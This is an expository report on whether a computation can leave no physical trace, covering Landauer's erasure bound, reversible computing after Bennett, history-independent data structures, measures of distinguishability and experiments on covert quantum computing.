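# Physical limits on erasing every trace of a past computation

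## What would it mean for a computation to leave no trace?

A computation is a physical process. While a program runs, transistors switch, charge moves on and off capacitors, current heats the chip and the chip heats the room. Deleting the program's data afterwards does not undo those events, and any of them may have left a mark. Whether anyone could remove every mark is a question for thermodynamics, quantum information theory, computer engineering and security. Practical versions of it arise when owners want to dispose of disks without revealing their contents, when people who share a computer want privacy from one another, and in some proposals for containing AI systems, which rely on running a system in a sealed machine and then wiping the machine.

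In this report, the *container* is the bounded physical system that runs the computation. The *surroundings* are everything outside the container that it can affect, such as air, light, power lines, logs and people. A *trace* is any physical difference between the world after someone has run the computation and cleaned up, and the world as it would have been if the container had stayed idle.

### Bits, entropy and reversible laws

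A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The word also means the 0 or 1 stored in a memory cell. Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about the state of a system. Claude Shannon's 1948 formula sums −p log₂ p over all possible states, where p is the probability of each state. A cell that certainly holds 0 has zero entropy, a cell equally likely to hold 0 or 1 has one bit of entropy, and a cell that holds 1 nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits. The von Neumann entropy is a close counterpart for quantum systems.

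An operation is logically reversible if its output always determines its input. Flipping a bit is reversible. The AND operation, which outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, is irreversible because its output does not determine its inputs (de Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves, 2025, *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon*). An output of 0 could come from any of three input pairs. Resetting a memory cell is irreversible for the same reason, since it forces the cell to a fixed value whatever it held before.

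An isolated quantum system changes by unitary evolution, which is reversible, so its entropy stays constant and no information about its past disappears. Frank (2018) applies this to computers in *Back to the Future*. Two different earlier states of an isolated system can never become the same later state, so a machine that seems to destroy a bit actually pushes it into the environment as heat. The Landauer bound is the least heat this can produce. A reset memory cell can look the same whatever it held, but the combined state of the cell and everything it has touched still depends on what it held.

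### The run-or-idle test

Suppose an operator tosses a fair coin. On heads, the operator runs the program in the container and then cleans the container as thoroughly as possible. On tails, the container stands idle for the same length of time. An inspector who knows the program, the cleaning method and how the container behaves in both cases then examines it and must say whether the program ran. If the best possible inspector does no better than guessing, the computation left no trace.

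Leaving no trace is a stricter demand than secrecy. *Toward Covert Quantum Computing* (Anderson, Datta and Bash, 2026) observes that existing methods of private computation hide a program's inputs, algorithm and outputs, but not the fact that a computation is taking place. The paper's set-up is very close to the run-or-idle test. Alice uses part of a shared quantum computer, and an adversary called Willie controls the rest and knows exactly which operations she would perform. Willie must decide whether Alice is idle or computing, when both are equally likely beforehand. Alice could trivially avoid detection by never computing anything, so the paper first requires that the computation be reliable. The same requirement applies to the container, but if the program's result leaves the container, the result is itself a trace. Willie also has an advantage over the inspector, because he can watch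 during the run, while the inspector arrives after the cleaning.

The comparison is with idleness, which is easy to confuse with blankness. Take a container with 1,000 memory cells that, left alone, would have held a random jumble of old data. An operator who runs a program and then sets every cell to 0 has removed the program's data and created a glaring clue, because an idle container would show 1,000 zeros by luck only once in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cases. If the operator wipes every container each night whether or not anyone has used it, the zeros give nothing away. (Real wipes can also fail in the ordinary sense and leave recoverable data behind, which engineers call data remanence.)

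Idle machines also drift, so an inspector has to measure that drift before attributing a change to a computation. Anderson and colleagues did this on two quantum processors, IQM's 54-qubit Emerald and IBM's 156-qubit ibm_fez (a qubit is the quantum version of a bit). They used qubits outside Alice's share as sensors and measured each sensor's frequency twice while Alice's qubits were idle, then again while they were running. A frequency shift counted as a detection only if it exceeded twice the typical difference between the two idle measurements, a threshold of 12.85 kHz on Emerald and 3.15 kHz on ibm_fez. One Emerald sensor shifted by 91.30 kHz. In the largest trials, 25 of 43 readings from sensors next to the active qubits counted as detections on Emerald, and 20 of 24 did on ibm_fez.

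So did 24 of 69 readings from more distant sensors on Emerald, which is a bigger problem for Alice. The theory had assumed that a computation affects only its immediate neighbours, in which case a border of idle qubits would hide it perfectly. A proof that a computation leaves no trace applies only to the channels included in the proof.

Computer scientists have a version of the test for the layout of data in memory. If an address book stores entries in order of arrival, adding a name and then deleting it leaves a gap, which shows that something was there. A data structure is *history independent* if an observer can learn nothing about past operations from its memory beyond its current contents. *History-Independent Concurrent Objects* (2024) credits Naor and Teague with the two standard forms, a weak one against an observer who sees the memory once and a strong one against an observer who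 sees it at several moments. In the strong form, as *Privacy-Preserving Learning-Augmented Data Structures* (2025) defines it, any two sets of operations that end in the same contents must leave indistinguishable memory. For a large class of structures, this means each possible content can have only one layout, as in an alphabetical list without gaps. The guarantee covers only the pattern of zeros and ones, so two cells that both read 0 may still differ in voltage or wear.

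### A number for the difference

"Better than a coin toss" needs a scale. Suppose the inspector's only instrument is a crude thermometer with three readings.

| Reading | Probability if idle | Probability if ran |
|---|---|---|
| Cool | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Mild | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Warm | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The distinguishability D of two probability distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they assign to each reading, here ½ (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when no reading is possible under both.

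D fixes the inspector's success rate. Any strategy amounts to choosing a set of readings, S, on which to say "ran". With equal odds, the inspector is right with probability

½ P(S if ran) + ½ [1 − P(S if idle)] = ½ [1 + P(S if ran) − P(S if idle)].

The best strategy picks the set that maximizes the difference between the two probabilities, and that maximum is D. The best success rate is therefore (1 + D)/2, which *Optimal Quantum Measurements with respect to the Fidelity* (2025) states alongside its quantum version. In the thermometer case this is 60%, which the inspector reaches by saying "ran" on warm, "idle" on cool and either one on mild.

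For quantum systems, the inspector must also choose which measurement to make, and different measurements produce different distributions. D for two quantum states is the largest D that any measurement could produce. It equals ½ tr|ρ − σ|, where the matrices ρ and σ encode what quantum theory predicts for each state. Physicists call it the trace distance, after the matrix operation tr, which is unrelated to the traces a computation leaves. *Quantum One-Way Functions and Related Cryptographic Primitives* (2026) proves a form of Helstrom's theorem that equates this formula with the largest difference any measurement can show in the probability of an outcome. The success rate is still (1 + D)/2.

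*Quantum information* (2009) rewrites that expression as D × 1 + (1 − D) × ½, as if the inspector learned the answer for certain with probability D and otherwise tossed a coin. The two states therefore behave differently with probability at most D in any task, including tests that nobody has invented yet. If they behaved differently more often in some task, the inspector could use that task as a measurement and beat the best possible success rate.

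### Three inspectors

The value of D depends on what the inspector may examine and with what means. Three cases give different answers often enough to deserve names:

- The **container-only inspector** may make any measurement that physics allows, on the container alone.
- The **whole-world inspector** may make any measurement that physics allows, on the container and its surroundings together.
- The **practical inspector** may examine both, but only with equipment and computing time that someone could really supply.

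Cleaning can defeat the container-only inspector. *Foundations and Measures of Quantum Non-Markovianity* (2012) explains that applying the same operation to two states of a system cannot increase the D between them, and that unitary evolution leaves D unchanged. When D falls for a system in contact with its environment, the information that distinguished the two states has flowed out of the system. If the boundary is widened to include the surroundings, the operator and the operator's coin, the whole evolves unitarily, and D for the whole cannot fall however thorough the cleaning. The whole-world inspector can therefore always succeed in principle, but it remains open whether there is anything to find beyond the record of the decision to run.

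The information that flows out can also lie in correlations between the container and its surroundings, so examining each separately could miss it completely if nobody compares the findings. Suppose a run leaves one random bit in the container and an identical copy outside, while an idle period leaves two unrelated random bits. An inspector who sees only one of the bits cannot tell the two cases apart, so D = 0. An inspector who compares the bits finds a match every time after a run and half the time after an idle period, so D = ½ and the success rate is 75%.

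A trace can exist even if no practical inspector can find it. Suppose a run fills a disk with a million bits computed from a secret 256-bit number, while an idle disk holds a million truly random bits. At most 2²⁵⁶ of the 2¹,⁰⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns can come from a run, so an inspector with unlimited time could check the disk against all of them and almost never be wrong. But if the generator is well designed, nobody knows a feasible test that does better than guessing.

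*Computational relative entropy* (Meyer, Raza and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this by allowing only feasible tests, meaning those whose number of elementary steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. Relative entropy is the rate at which an inspector's chance of a wrong verdict shrinks as the number of copies of the state grows. For some pairs of states, this rate is infinite when any test is allowed but effectively zero when only feasible tests are. If the states must also be feasible to prepare, the result relies on the unproved assumption that certain functions are easy to compute and hard to invert, even for a quantum computer. *Accessible Quantum Correlations Under Complexity Constraints* (2026) finds a similar gap for correlations. Under another unproved assumption from cryptography, two systems can share strong correlations that a computationally limited observer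 cannot access, even one who knows how the systems were prepared.

The practical inspector's finding of "no trace" is therefore provisional, because better instruments or a broken cipher can later overturn it. But the practical inspector is not always the weakest of the three. With a cheap power meter on the supply line, this inspector may detect a computation that someone with a perfect laboratory would miss by examining only the container.

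### How weak clues add up

A difference smaller than the noise can still help an inspector detect a past computation. Suppose each measurement the inspector can make has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a past run shifts the average reading by 0.05. One measurement then raises the inspector's chance of correctly guessing whether the run happened from 50% to 51%.

Suppose the inspector adds up 10,000 independent measurements of this kind. The shifts all point the same way and total 500. The noise partly cancels, so its standard deviation grows only to 100, the square root of 10,000. The combined shift is therefore 5 standard deviations. If the inspector sets a threshold halfway between the two averages, 2.5 standard deviations from each, the inspector is right about 99.4% of the time.

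| Independent measurements | Combined shift, in standard deviations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 51.0% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 59.9% |
| 1,600 | 2 | 84.1% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 99.4% |

When the shifts differ in size, the combined shift is the square root of the sum of their squares. This rule is standard in differential privacy, the study of how much a published result reveals about whether any one person's data went into it. That is like asking whether a program ran or the machine sat idle, but about a record instead of a program. *Identification, Amplification and Measurement* (2022) describes the attacker's problem as telling two bell curves apart from a single observation, and *One-Shot Private Confidence Regions via Resampling* (2026) gives the rule for any number of combined results. Memory chips provide a large number of measurements. Ten billion cells make up only 1.25 gigabytes,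 and a shift of 0.00005 standard deviations in each cell is enough for the same 99.4%.

To hold the inspector to 52% accuracy over 10,000 measurements, the operator must keep each shift to about 0.001 standard deviations. *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (2024) explains the same trade-off for hidden radio messages, where the longest message that a sender can transmit both reliably and covertly grows only as the square root of the number of channel uses. Anderson and colleagues derive a matching limit for repeated computations. If their bound caps the inspector's edge over guessing at δ after one run, it caps the edge at δ√k after k independent runs.

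These results depend on the measurements being independent and on the inspector knowing the idle baseline. If all the readings share an error, say a thermometer offset with a standard deviation of 0.05, averaging cannot remove it. The inspector's success rate over 10,000 readings then drops from 99.4% to about 69%, and a million more readings with the same thermometer would barely improve it.

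## What does it cost to erase a bit, and where does the bit go?

The most direct way to clean a container is to reset every cell of its memory to 0. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a reset must release a minimum amount of heat. His reasoning also explains where the old bit goes.

### The least heat a reset can release

A memory cell can be made from a box with one gas molecule inside and a partition across the middle. The molecule is on the left for 0 and on the right for 1. To reset the cell to 0, an operator removes the partition, which lets the molecule move through the whole box, and then slowly pushes in a piston from the right until the molecule is confined to the left half. The operator does not need to know where the molecule started.

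A one-molecule gas at temperature T in a volume V exerts an average pressure of kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). The piston does kT ln 2 of work in halving the volume, which is the sum of pressure times change in volume. The gas ends at its starting temperature, so it keeps none of this energy, and the surroundings receive all of it as heat.

No machine can go below this figure if it leaves the surroundings looking the same whether it erased a 0 or a 1. Norton's *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure* (2025) and Oriols and Nikolić's *Limits, applicability and generalizations of the Landauer's erasure principle* (2020) both derive the limit by comparing sets of microstates. A microstate specifies the position and momentum of every particle in the cell and its surroundings. Many microstates look alike on a large scale, and the entropy of a large-scale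 state is k ln W, where W measures how many microstates belong to it.

1. Before the reset, the cell holds either 0 or 1. Each value corresponds to a set of microstates of size W, and the two sets do not overlap.
2. The microscopic laws are reversible. As the particles move, each set keeps its size (Liouville's theorem), and the two sets never come to overlap.
3. After the reset, the cell holds 0 in both cases. The two sets still do not overlap, so they must now differ in the surroundings.
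4. If the surroundings look the same on a large scale in both cases, one large-scale state contains both sets. Its size is at least 2W.
5. The entropy has therefore risen by at least k ln 2. The cell accounts for none of the rise, and surroundings in equilibrium at temperature T can absorb that much entropy only by taking in at least kT ln 2 of heat.

At 300 K, roughly room temperature, the Landauer bound is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Resetting a terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits, must release at least 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ joules, enough to lift a one-milligram grain of sand about 2 millimetres.

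*Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) gives a shorter and more common derivation. Resetting a random bit removes one bit of entropy, or k ln 2 in physical units, from the cell. Total entropy cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least that much. On this reasoning, resetting a more predictable bit can release less heat. A cell that holds 1 nine times in ten would release at least 0.33 kT, compared with 0.69 kT for a random bit. Data that a program has computed from inputs still in memory add no uncertainty, so uncomputing can in principle remove them without releasing this minimum heat.

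### Where the bit goes

A machine can avoid the heat if it breaks the condition in step 4. Oriols and Nikolić describe a cell made of a ball that sits on the left or the right. A second ball strikes the first only if the first is on the left, and knocks it to the right. The first ball ends up on the right in either case, and an ideal collision releases no heat. But the second ball changes course only if it hits the first, so anyone who looks at it can read the old bit. Somebody must also restore the second ball before the machine can work again, and doing that releases the heat that the collision avoided.

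Norton calls a reset *weak* if it may leave the surroundings in different states for different old values of the bit, and *strong* if it must leave them in the same large-scale state. The old value survives even a strong reset. In Norton's picture, the two sets of microstates, one for each old value, stretch into thin threads that interleave throughout the new large-scale state. A thermometer cannot distinguish the threads, but each still corresponds to only one old value.

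A reset therefore cleans the container by changing the surroundings, where the whole-world inspector could still find the bit. The no-hiding theorem is the exact quantum version of this idea. The amount of heat reveals less, because a strong reset can release the same heat for a 0 as for a 1. A practical inspector who measured the heat would learn at most that somebody had reset the cell, which reveals nothing new if the cell is wiped every night.

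### Tests on a bead and on cold atoms

*Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues, 2012) reported the first direct test, half a century after Landauer's paper. The experiment used a silica bead 2 micrometres across, suspended in water, as a one-bit memory. A laser switched between two points 10,000 times a second, which in effect gave the bead two neighbouring wells to sit in, the left for 0 and the right for 1. At full laser power, the barrier between the wells was more than 8 kT high, and the bead would have taken about 3,000 seconds to cross it by chance.

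To reset the bit to 1, the researchers first lowered the barrier to 2.2 kT over one second. They then moved the water cell with a small motor, so that the flow dragged the bead towards the right-hand well with steadily growing force. They then stopped the flow and raised the barrier again. A camera recorded the bead's position 502 times a second. The researchers calculated the heat from the bead's movement and the force on it, typically averaging over more than 600 cycles.

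Slow resets released less heat than fast ones, and the average levelled off at the Landauer bound of kT ln 2. Single cycles sometimes released less than that, or even absorbed heat, because random collisions with water molecules pushed the bead in the right direction. In their 2015 account, Bérut and colleagues fitted the average heat with a constant plus a term inversely proportional to the duration of the drag. The fitted constant was 0.72 kT, and the predicted value was 0.69 kT. With the constant held at the predicted value, the fit gives about 2.3 kT for a 5-second drag and about 1 kT for a 30-second one.

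These resets were imperfect, which complicates the comparison. In 2012 the success rate never rose above about 95%, and the 2015 fit includes only cycles in which the bead ended in the intended well. A reset that sometimes fails leaves some uncertainty about the bit, so the minimum heat it must release is lower. For one setting with 80% success, that minimum is 0.19 kT, and the average over all cycles was 0.26 kT. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) describes the bead experiment as a first test under partial erasure and repeats the operation with wells that exist only as forces from a feedback system. *Information Is Not Physical* (2026) also lists nanomagnetic memory bits among the systems in which the heat approaches kT ln 2 as erasure slows.

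A more general form of the principle is an equality. If a system and its surroundings start out uncorrelated, and the surroundings start in thermal equilibrium, then (with entropy in units of k)

heat released ÷ kT = entropy lost by the system + correlations created + disturbance of the surroundings.

Neither of the last two terms can be negative, and dropping them leaves the Landauer bound. In *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime*, Aimet, Tajik and colleagues (2025) measured the terms of a version that also allows for initial correlations. They held two clouds of ultracold rubidium atoms close enough for atoms to tunnel between them. They then raised a barrier between the clouds within about 2 milliseconds and let them evolve for up to 65 milliseconds. Finally, they switched off the traps so that the clouds fell, spread and overlapped. The resulting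 interference pattern showed how the two clouds differed along their 49-micrometre length.

Each measurement destroyed the clouds, so the team repeated the experiment many times and reconstructed the quantum state from the patterns. In the analysis, they treated one stretch of the clouds' length as the system and the rest as its surroundings. The results matched the theory. The growth of correlations between the two parts was the largest term, and the energy that passed into the surroundings was a minor one.

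This experiment shows more than the bead did about where information goes, because Aimet and colleagues could follow the growth of correlations that examining either part alone would miss. It is not a better test of kT ln 2, since nobody reset a bit. Jens Eisert, who led the theory group, calls the principle "already a valid theorem" in TU Wien's *The Quantum Physics of Forgetting Information*, and is more interested in what the atoms reveal beyond it.

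*Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (2026) examines how the work needed for erasure changes with its speed in a memory with little friction. *Quantum vs Classical Erasure* (2026) concludes that quantum and classical erasure have the same lower bound on energy but use different amounts above it. The bound depends on the surroundings being in ordinary thermal equilibrium. *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath* (2026) concerns a bath pushed out of its usual state by a "demon", the physicists' name for a device that acts on what it measures.

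### Ordinary computers are far above the bound

In 2012, Bérut and colleagues put the energy of one logic operation in a silicon chip at about 1,000 times the Landauer bound, and cited predictions that chips would reach the bound within a couple of decades. Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues write in their 2025 review, *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, that modern computers use a billion times more energy than the bound. The two figures probably measure different things, perhaps a single gate and a whole machine.

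Erasing a terabyte at 1,000 times the bound takes about 0.00002 joules. At a billion times the bound, it takes 23 joules, enough to warm a teaspoon of water by about 1 °C. A disk drive that draws 5 watts and takes two hours to overwrite a terabyte uses 36,000 joules, over a trillion times the bound, so the unavoidable heat is a tiny share of the total.

### Why no reset is perfect

Suppose a cell in thermal equilibrium with its surroundings has two states, 0 and 1, and 1 has the higher energy. A larger energy gap makes 1 less likely. The probability of 1 is 1/(1 + exp(gap/kT)), or about exp(−gap/kT) when the gap is large.

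| Energy gap | Chance that a cell wrongly holds 1 | Expected wrong cells in a terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 8 kT | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.7 billion |
| 20 kT | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 16,000 |
| 30 kT | 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.75 |
| 46 kT | 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.00000008 |

An error rate of 10⁻²⁰ thus needs a gap of about 46 kT. At room temperature this is 1.2 electronvolts, the energy an electron gains by crossing 1.2 volts. Such a cell is in practice always 0, but no finite gap reduces the error rate to zero.

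*Landauer vs. Nernst* (Taranto, Bakhshinezhad and colleagues, 2023) proves that other methods have the same limit. When a machine at temperature T resets a random bit, one interaction can reduce the chance of a wrong value by at most a factor of exp(−gap/kT), where gap is the machine's largest energy gap. A cell that is certain to hold its lowest-energy value is in effect at absolute zero, so this limit is a form of the third law of thermodynamics, under which nobody can cool anything to absolute zero with finite resources.

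The resources are energy, time and what Taranto and colleagues call control complexity, and an operator can trade one for another. For example, suppose the operator resets a random bit by swapping it with a helper cell that has an energy gap of 46 kT. The helper almost certainly held 0, so the memory cell now holds 0 with an error probability of 10⁻²⁰. The helper now holds the random bit, so half the time it is 46 kT above its lowest state and releases that energy as heat when it settles. The average heat released is 23 kT, or 33 times the Landauer bound.

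The operator can save energy by taking more time. Suppose the cell swaps with 46 helpers in turn, whose gaps rise in steps of 1 kT up to the same 46 kT. Most of the randomness leaves the cell during the first few swaps, when the gaps are small and so take little energy to fill.

| Number of swaps | Step between gaps | Average heat per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 kT | 23 kT |
| 46 | 1 kT | 0.96 kT |
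| 460 | 0.1 kT | 0.72 kT |
| Unlimited | Vanishing | 0.69 kT |

Combining all the swaps into one operation also saves time, but it requires control complexity, because the operation must couple the cell to a huge range of finely spaced energy levels in exactly the right way. Taranto and colleagues show that an exact reset is possible if any one of the three resources is unlimited, and impossible if all three are finite. An operator who can draw energy only from a heat engine cannot reach the Landauer bound, and no amount of heat makes up for a shortage of both time and complexity.

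The third law is less of an obstacle to a clean container than it may seem, because a cell need not be a perfect 0 to carry no trace of its old value. After an exact swap, the cell's state comes entirely from the helper. Any errors in that state are equally likely whatever the cell used to hold, so an inspector can't use them to learn the old value.

Errors leave a trace if their rate depends on the old value. Suppose a cell that held 0 wrongly ends up at 1 once in 1,000 resets, and a cell that held 1 does so twice in 1,000. D for one cell is only 0.001. But an inspector who examines 10,000 cells should find about 10 errors if they all held 0 and about 20 if they all held 1.

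### Is the principle proved or assumed?

Landauer's principle is famous largely because of Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts fast molecules from slow ones. The demon seems to break the second law of thermodynamics, under which total entropy does not fall. Charles Bennett of IBM argued that the demon must eventually reset its memory, and that the heat released by the reset cancels its gains. Critics replied that the usual derivation of the principle assumes the second law, so the principle cannot explain why the demon fails to break it. In *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, Bennett (2011) grants that the principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law, but argues that it still has explanatory power.

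Myrvold (2020), in *Shakin' All Over*, gives a stronger reply, a proof that does not take the second law as a premise. The proof assumes that the memory and its surroundings together obey the reversible microscopic laws, and that the surroundings begin in thermal equilibrium and uncorrelated with the memory. A version of the second law for averages then follows as a theorem. So does a limit on any procedure that takes two distinguishable states to the same final state. If it creates entropy δ₀ when it starts from one state and δ₁ when it starts from the other, then

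exp(−δ₀/k) + exp(−δ₁/k) ≤ 1.

A procedure that creates only about 0.1k of entropy from one starting state must create at least 2.3k from the other, and the plain average of the two must be at least k ln 2. The circularity objection does not apply to this proof, because the proof makes an assumption about how the surroundings begin, not about how entropy must behave afterwards.

Norton accepts that a strong reset must dissipate energy, but rejects the shorter derivation, which assigns extra entropy to a cell just because nobody knows what it holds. The molecule in the box is on one side or the other, and ignorance does not change how it behaves. If the unknown bit already had the entropy of an undivided box, removing the partition would create no entropy. But removing it lets the gas expand into empty space, which is a standard example of an irreversible process. Norton therefore attributes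 the dissipation to the requirement that one procedure work for both values. On this view, resetting a cell that holds 1 nine times in ten still dissipates the full kT ln 2.

*Disentangling Brillouin's Negentropy Law of Information and Landauer's Law on Data Erasure* (2026) argues that Landauer confused information, a global concept, with data, a local material object, and that the result is incompatible with thermodynamics. *Information Is Not Physical* (2026) accepts that erasure releases heat, but attributes the heat to collapsing two possibilities into one and does not take it as evidence that information is a physical thing. Neither objection much weakens the derivation from microstates, which needs only reversible laws and two states that end up looking alike.

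Norton also objects that fluctuations can reverse a process at the scale of single molecules. If the process creates only k ln 2 of entropy, it is just twice as likely to be complete as to have slipped back to its starting point. Odds of 20 to 1 require about 3k, and by the same formula odds of 10²⁰ to 1 require 46k. Norton concludes that real erasure can never come close to the Landauer bound. Myrvold answers that the bound concerns averages, so large fluctuations in single runs do not matter, and that an operator who works slowly enough can bring the average as close to the bound as desired.

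The series of swaps shows why Myrvold and Norton disagree. It achieves an error of 10⁻²⁰ for an average of 0.72 kT, but only if each swap happens exactly and on schedule without further dissipation. Myrvold leaves the source of the controlling forces out of the calculation. Norton treats the cell and everything that acts on it as a single system running on its own, and such a system must create entropy to move reliably from one step to the next.

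The bead experiment is compatible with both accounts. It supports Myrvold by showing that the heat released by the bead itself can approach kT ln 2 despite strong fluctuations. But this figure excludes the apparatus. The laser holding the bead ran at 15 milliwatts or more, which is over 10¹⁸ kT per second.

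## Can a computation be undone instead of erased?

Resetting a cell pushes its old value into the surroundings. To avoid leaving that trace, an operator can try to undo the computation step by step. In 1961 Landauer recognized that a machine can make any operation reversible by storing the information it would otherwise lose. But according to Frank, Landauer thought this only postponed the erasure, because the memory would eventually fill up. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed how to empty that memory without resetting it.

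### Compute, copy, run backwards

Bennett's method works for any program. It gives the machine a "history tape", an extra stretch of memory that starts blank (Vitányi 2005, *Time, Space, and Energy in Reversible Computing*).

1. The machine runs the program. At each step it also writes down on the history tape which rule it has just applied, so that it can always work out the state it came from.
2. The machine copies the answer into blank cells elsewhere.
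3. The machine runs backwards. It reads the last entry on the history tape, undoes that step, blanks the entry and moves on to the one before.

At the end the history tape is blank, and the machine holds only the input and the answer. Works in Progress compares the method to a hiker who retraces their steps and removes all evidence of having passed. (Lecerf had described a reversible simulation of ordinary programs in 1963, but few people noticed.)

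The Toffoli gate acts on three bits. It flips the third if the first two are both 1 and otherwise does nothing, so applying it twice restores the original bits. If the third bit starts at 0, applying the gate once sets it to the AND of the other two. Thomsen's *Design of Reversible Computing Systems* (2012) explains that Landauer had already used this gate to make AND reversible.

The circuit has four cells: the inputs a and b, a work cell w and an answer cell r. To copy w into r, the machine flips r if w is 1. The table gives the contents of a, b, w and r, in that order, for each possible input.

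| Stage | a = 0, b = 0 | a = 0, b = 1 | a = 1, b = 0 | a = 1, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0000 | 0100 | 1000 | 1100 |
| Toffoli gate on a, b, w | 0000 | 0100 | 1000 | 1110 |
| Copy w into r | 0000 | 0100 | 1000 | 1111 |
| Toffoli gate on a, b, w again | 0000 | 0100 | 1000 | 1101 |

The work cell w returns to 0 in every column without being reset. A single AND doesn't need w, because the gate could write directly into r, but longer calculations need such cells. For example, to find the AND of three bits a, b and c, a machine can put a AND b in w, apply a Toffoli gate to w, c and r, and then repeat the first gate to clear w.

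The undo works only if nothing disturbs the data in the meantime. If stray radiation flips a from 1 to 0 just after the copy in the last column, the cells hold 0111, the second Toffoli gate does nothing, and w stays at 1.

Li and Vitányi's *Reversibility and Adiabatic Computation* uses "cancelling" to mean blanking a value using a copy that the program guarantees is identical. After a program sets y to the value of x, it can blank x reversibly, because x can be restored from y. A value elsewhere in memory that matches only by chance can't be used this way, because the program doesn't guarantee the match.

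Cancelling can remove more than the history. While the input is still in memory, the operator can run the program again, cancel the old answer against the new one and run the program backwards, which leaves only the input. If each answer comes from only one input, the operator can instead keep the answer and remove the input. Thomsen credits Bennett with this extension, which uses a second round of computing, copying and uncomputing to work out the input from the answer and cancel the original input. Removing the input this way fails for an irreversible operation such as AND.

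### The price in time and memory

Bennett's 1973 method takes little extra time but a lot of memory. A program that runs for T steps in S memory cells needs roughly S + T cells when it keeps a full history, so one that runs for a trillion steps in a few kilobytes would need about a trillion history entries.

In 1989 Bennett published a scheme that needs far less memory. It divides the program into segments and stores checkpoints, complete snapshots of the machine, between segments. After storing a later checkpoint, the machine uncomputes an earlier one to free memory. But it can remove a checkpoint only by recomputing it from the one before, and if it has already removed that one, it must rebuild it first.

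Li and Vitányi analyse the scheme as a game with pebbles on a row of numbered squares. Each pebble stands for a stored checkpoint. The player may place or remove a pebble on square 1 at any time, but on any other square only while the square before it holds a pebble. To win, the player must place a pebble on the last square and then clear the board.

Two pebbles are enough for three squares. The player places pebbles on 1 and 2, then removes the one on 1 and places it on 3. The machine then copies the answer. The player removes the pebble from 3, puts it back on 1, and removes the pebble on 2 and then the one on 1. This takes eight moves, while a player with three pebbles needs six. In general, n pebbles can win on a row of 2ⁿ − 1 squares in about 3ⁿ moves, and Li and Vitányi prove that no strategy with n pebbles can win on a longer row.

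The full scheme has two settings, k and n. To cover kⁿ segments of the original program, it runs (2k − 1)ⁿ segments forwards or backwards and needs room for n(k − 1) + 1 checkpoints. The table applies these formulas to a program of 1,048,576 segments.

| k | n | Checkpoints stored | Segments run | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 1 | 1,048,576 | 2.1 million | 2 times |
| 1,024 | 2 | 2,047 | 4.2 million | 4 times |
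| 32 | 4 | 125 | 15.8 million | 15 times |
| 4 | 10 | 31 | 282 million | 269 times |
| 2 | 20 | 21 | 3.5 billion | 3,325 times |

These runs end with the final checkpoint still in memory. Copying the answer out of it and then undoing everything doubles the time.

Going from the first row to the second cuts the number of checkpoints by a factor of 512 and only doubles the time, but removing the last ten checkpoints multiplies the time by another factor of 12. For a fixed n, the slowdown stays below 2ⁿ however long the program is, so even a very long computation can be undone with a tolerable slowdown if it has some memory to spare.

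A machine that is short of memory can also reset some checkpoints. Li and Vitányi calculate that saving the space of j checkpoints this way takes (2ʲ⁺² − 1)S bit resets, where S is now the size of one checkpoint. Saving one checkpoint takes 7S resets, and saving five takes 127S. All those bits go into the surroundings, which the operator was trying to avoid.

### Removing a record without its history

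Suppose the container holds a record x, and nobody has kept the history of how it came about. Resetting it bit by bit is not the cheapest way to remove it. If time is unlimited, the number of bits that a machine must reset is only the length of the shortest program that prints x, give or take a small logarithmic term. This length is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, in effect the size of its best possible compression. Li and Vitányi give a proof of the result, and Vitányi's survey sets out a procedure that approaches the limit:

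1. Choose a time limit t. Try out all programs shorter than x, reversibly, and find the shortest one that prints x within t steps.
2. Copy that program and run the search backwards, so that it leaves no debris.
3. Use the short program to produce a second copy of x, cancel the original against it, and run backwards again.
4. Reset the short program.

The first million binary digits of π look random, but a program of perhaps a thousand bits can print them. Reversibly compressing a record of the digits to that program before erasing it therefore lowers the Landauer bound on the heat about a thousandfold. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, so compressing it first barely lowers the bound.

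This is impractical because the search takes about 2ᴸ × t steps for a record of L bits. With L = 100 and a limit t of only 100 steps per candidate, a machine that performs a billion billion steps per second would need about 4 million years. A larger t may yield a shorter program, and Vitányi reports that for some records the number of resets falls with each of a series of increases in t. But no general method can tell whether a candidate that is still running will ever finish, so the machine cannot determine when it has found the shortest program.

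Bennett's method avoids the search because the program and its input already give the operator a short description of every intermediate result. An operator who plans to undo a computation should therefore keep both until the undo is complete.

Compression reduces the heat but not the trace. The thousand bits that the machine resets at the end encode the entire million-bit record, so a whole-world inspector who recovered them from the surroundings could reconstruct it.

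### What is left after a perfect undo

Even if the hardware makes no errors and releases no heat, any answer the operator keeps is still a trace of the computation. In the AND circuit, with all four inputs equally likely, the answer cell holds 1 a quarter of the time after a run and never after an idle period. D is therefore 0.25, and the inspector guesses correctly 62.5% of the time. For a 20-bit answer with all values equally likely, D is above 0.999999.

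An AND result of 0 looks the same as a blank cell, but it also leaves a trace once someone uses it. Anyone who knows the circuit ran and reads the 0 learns that the inputs were not both 1. Cancelling the contents of the answer cell afterwards does not make the reader forget this.

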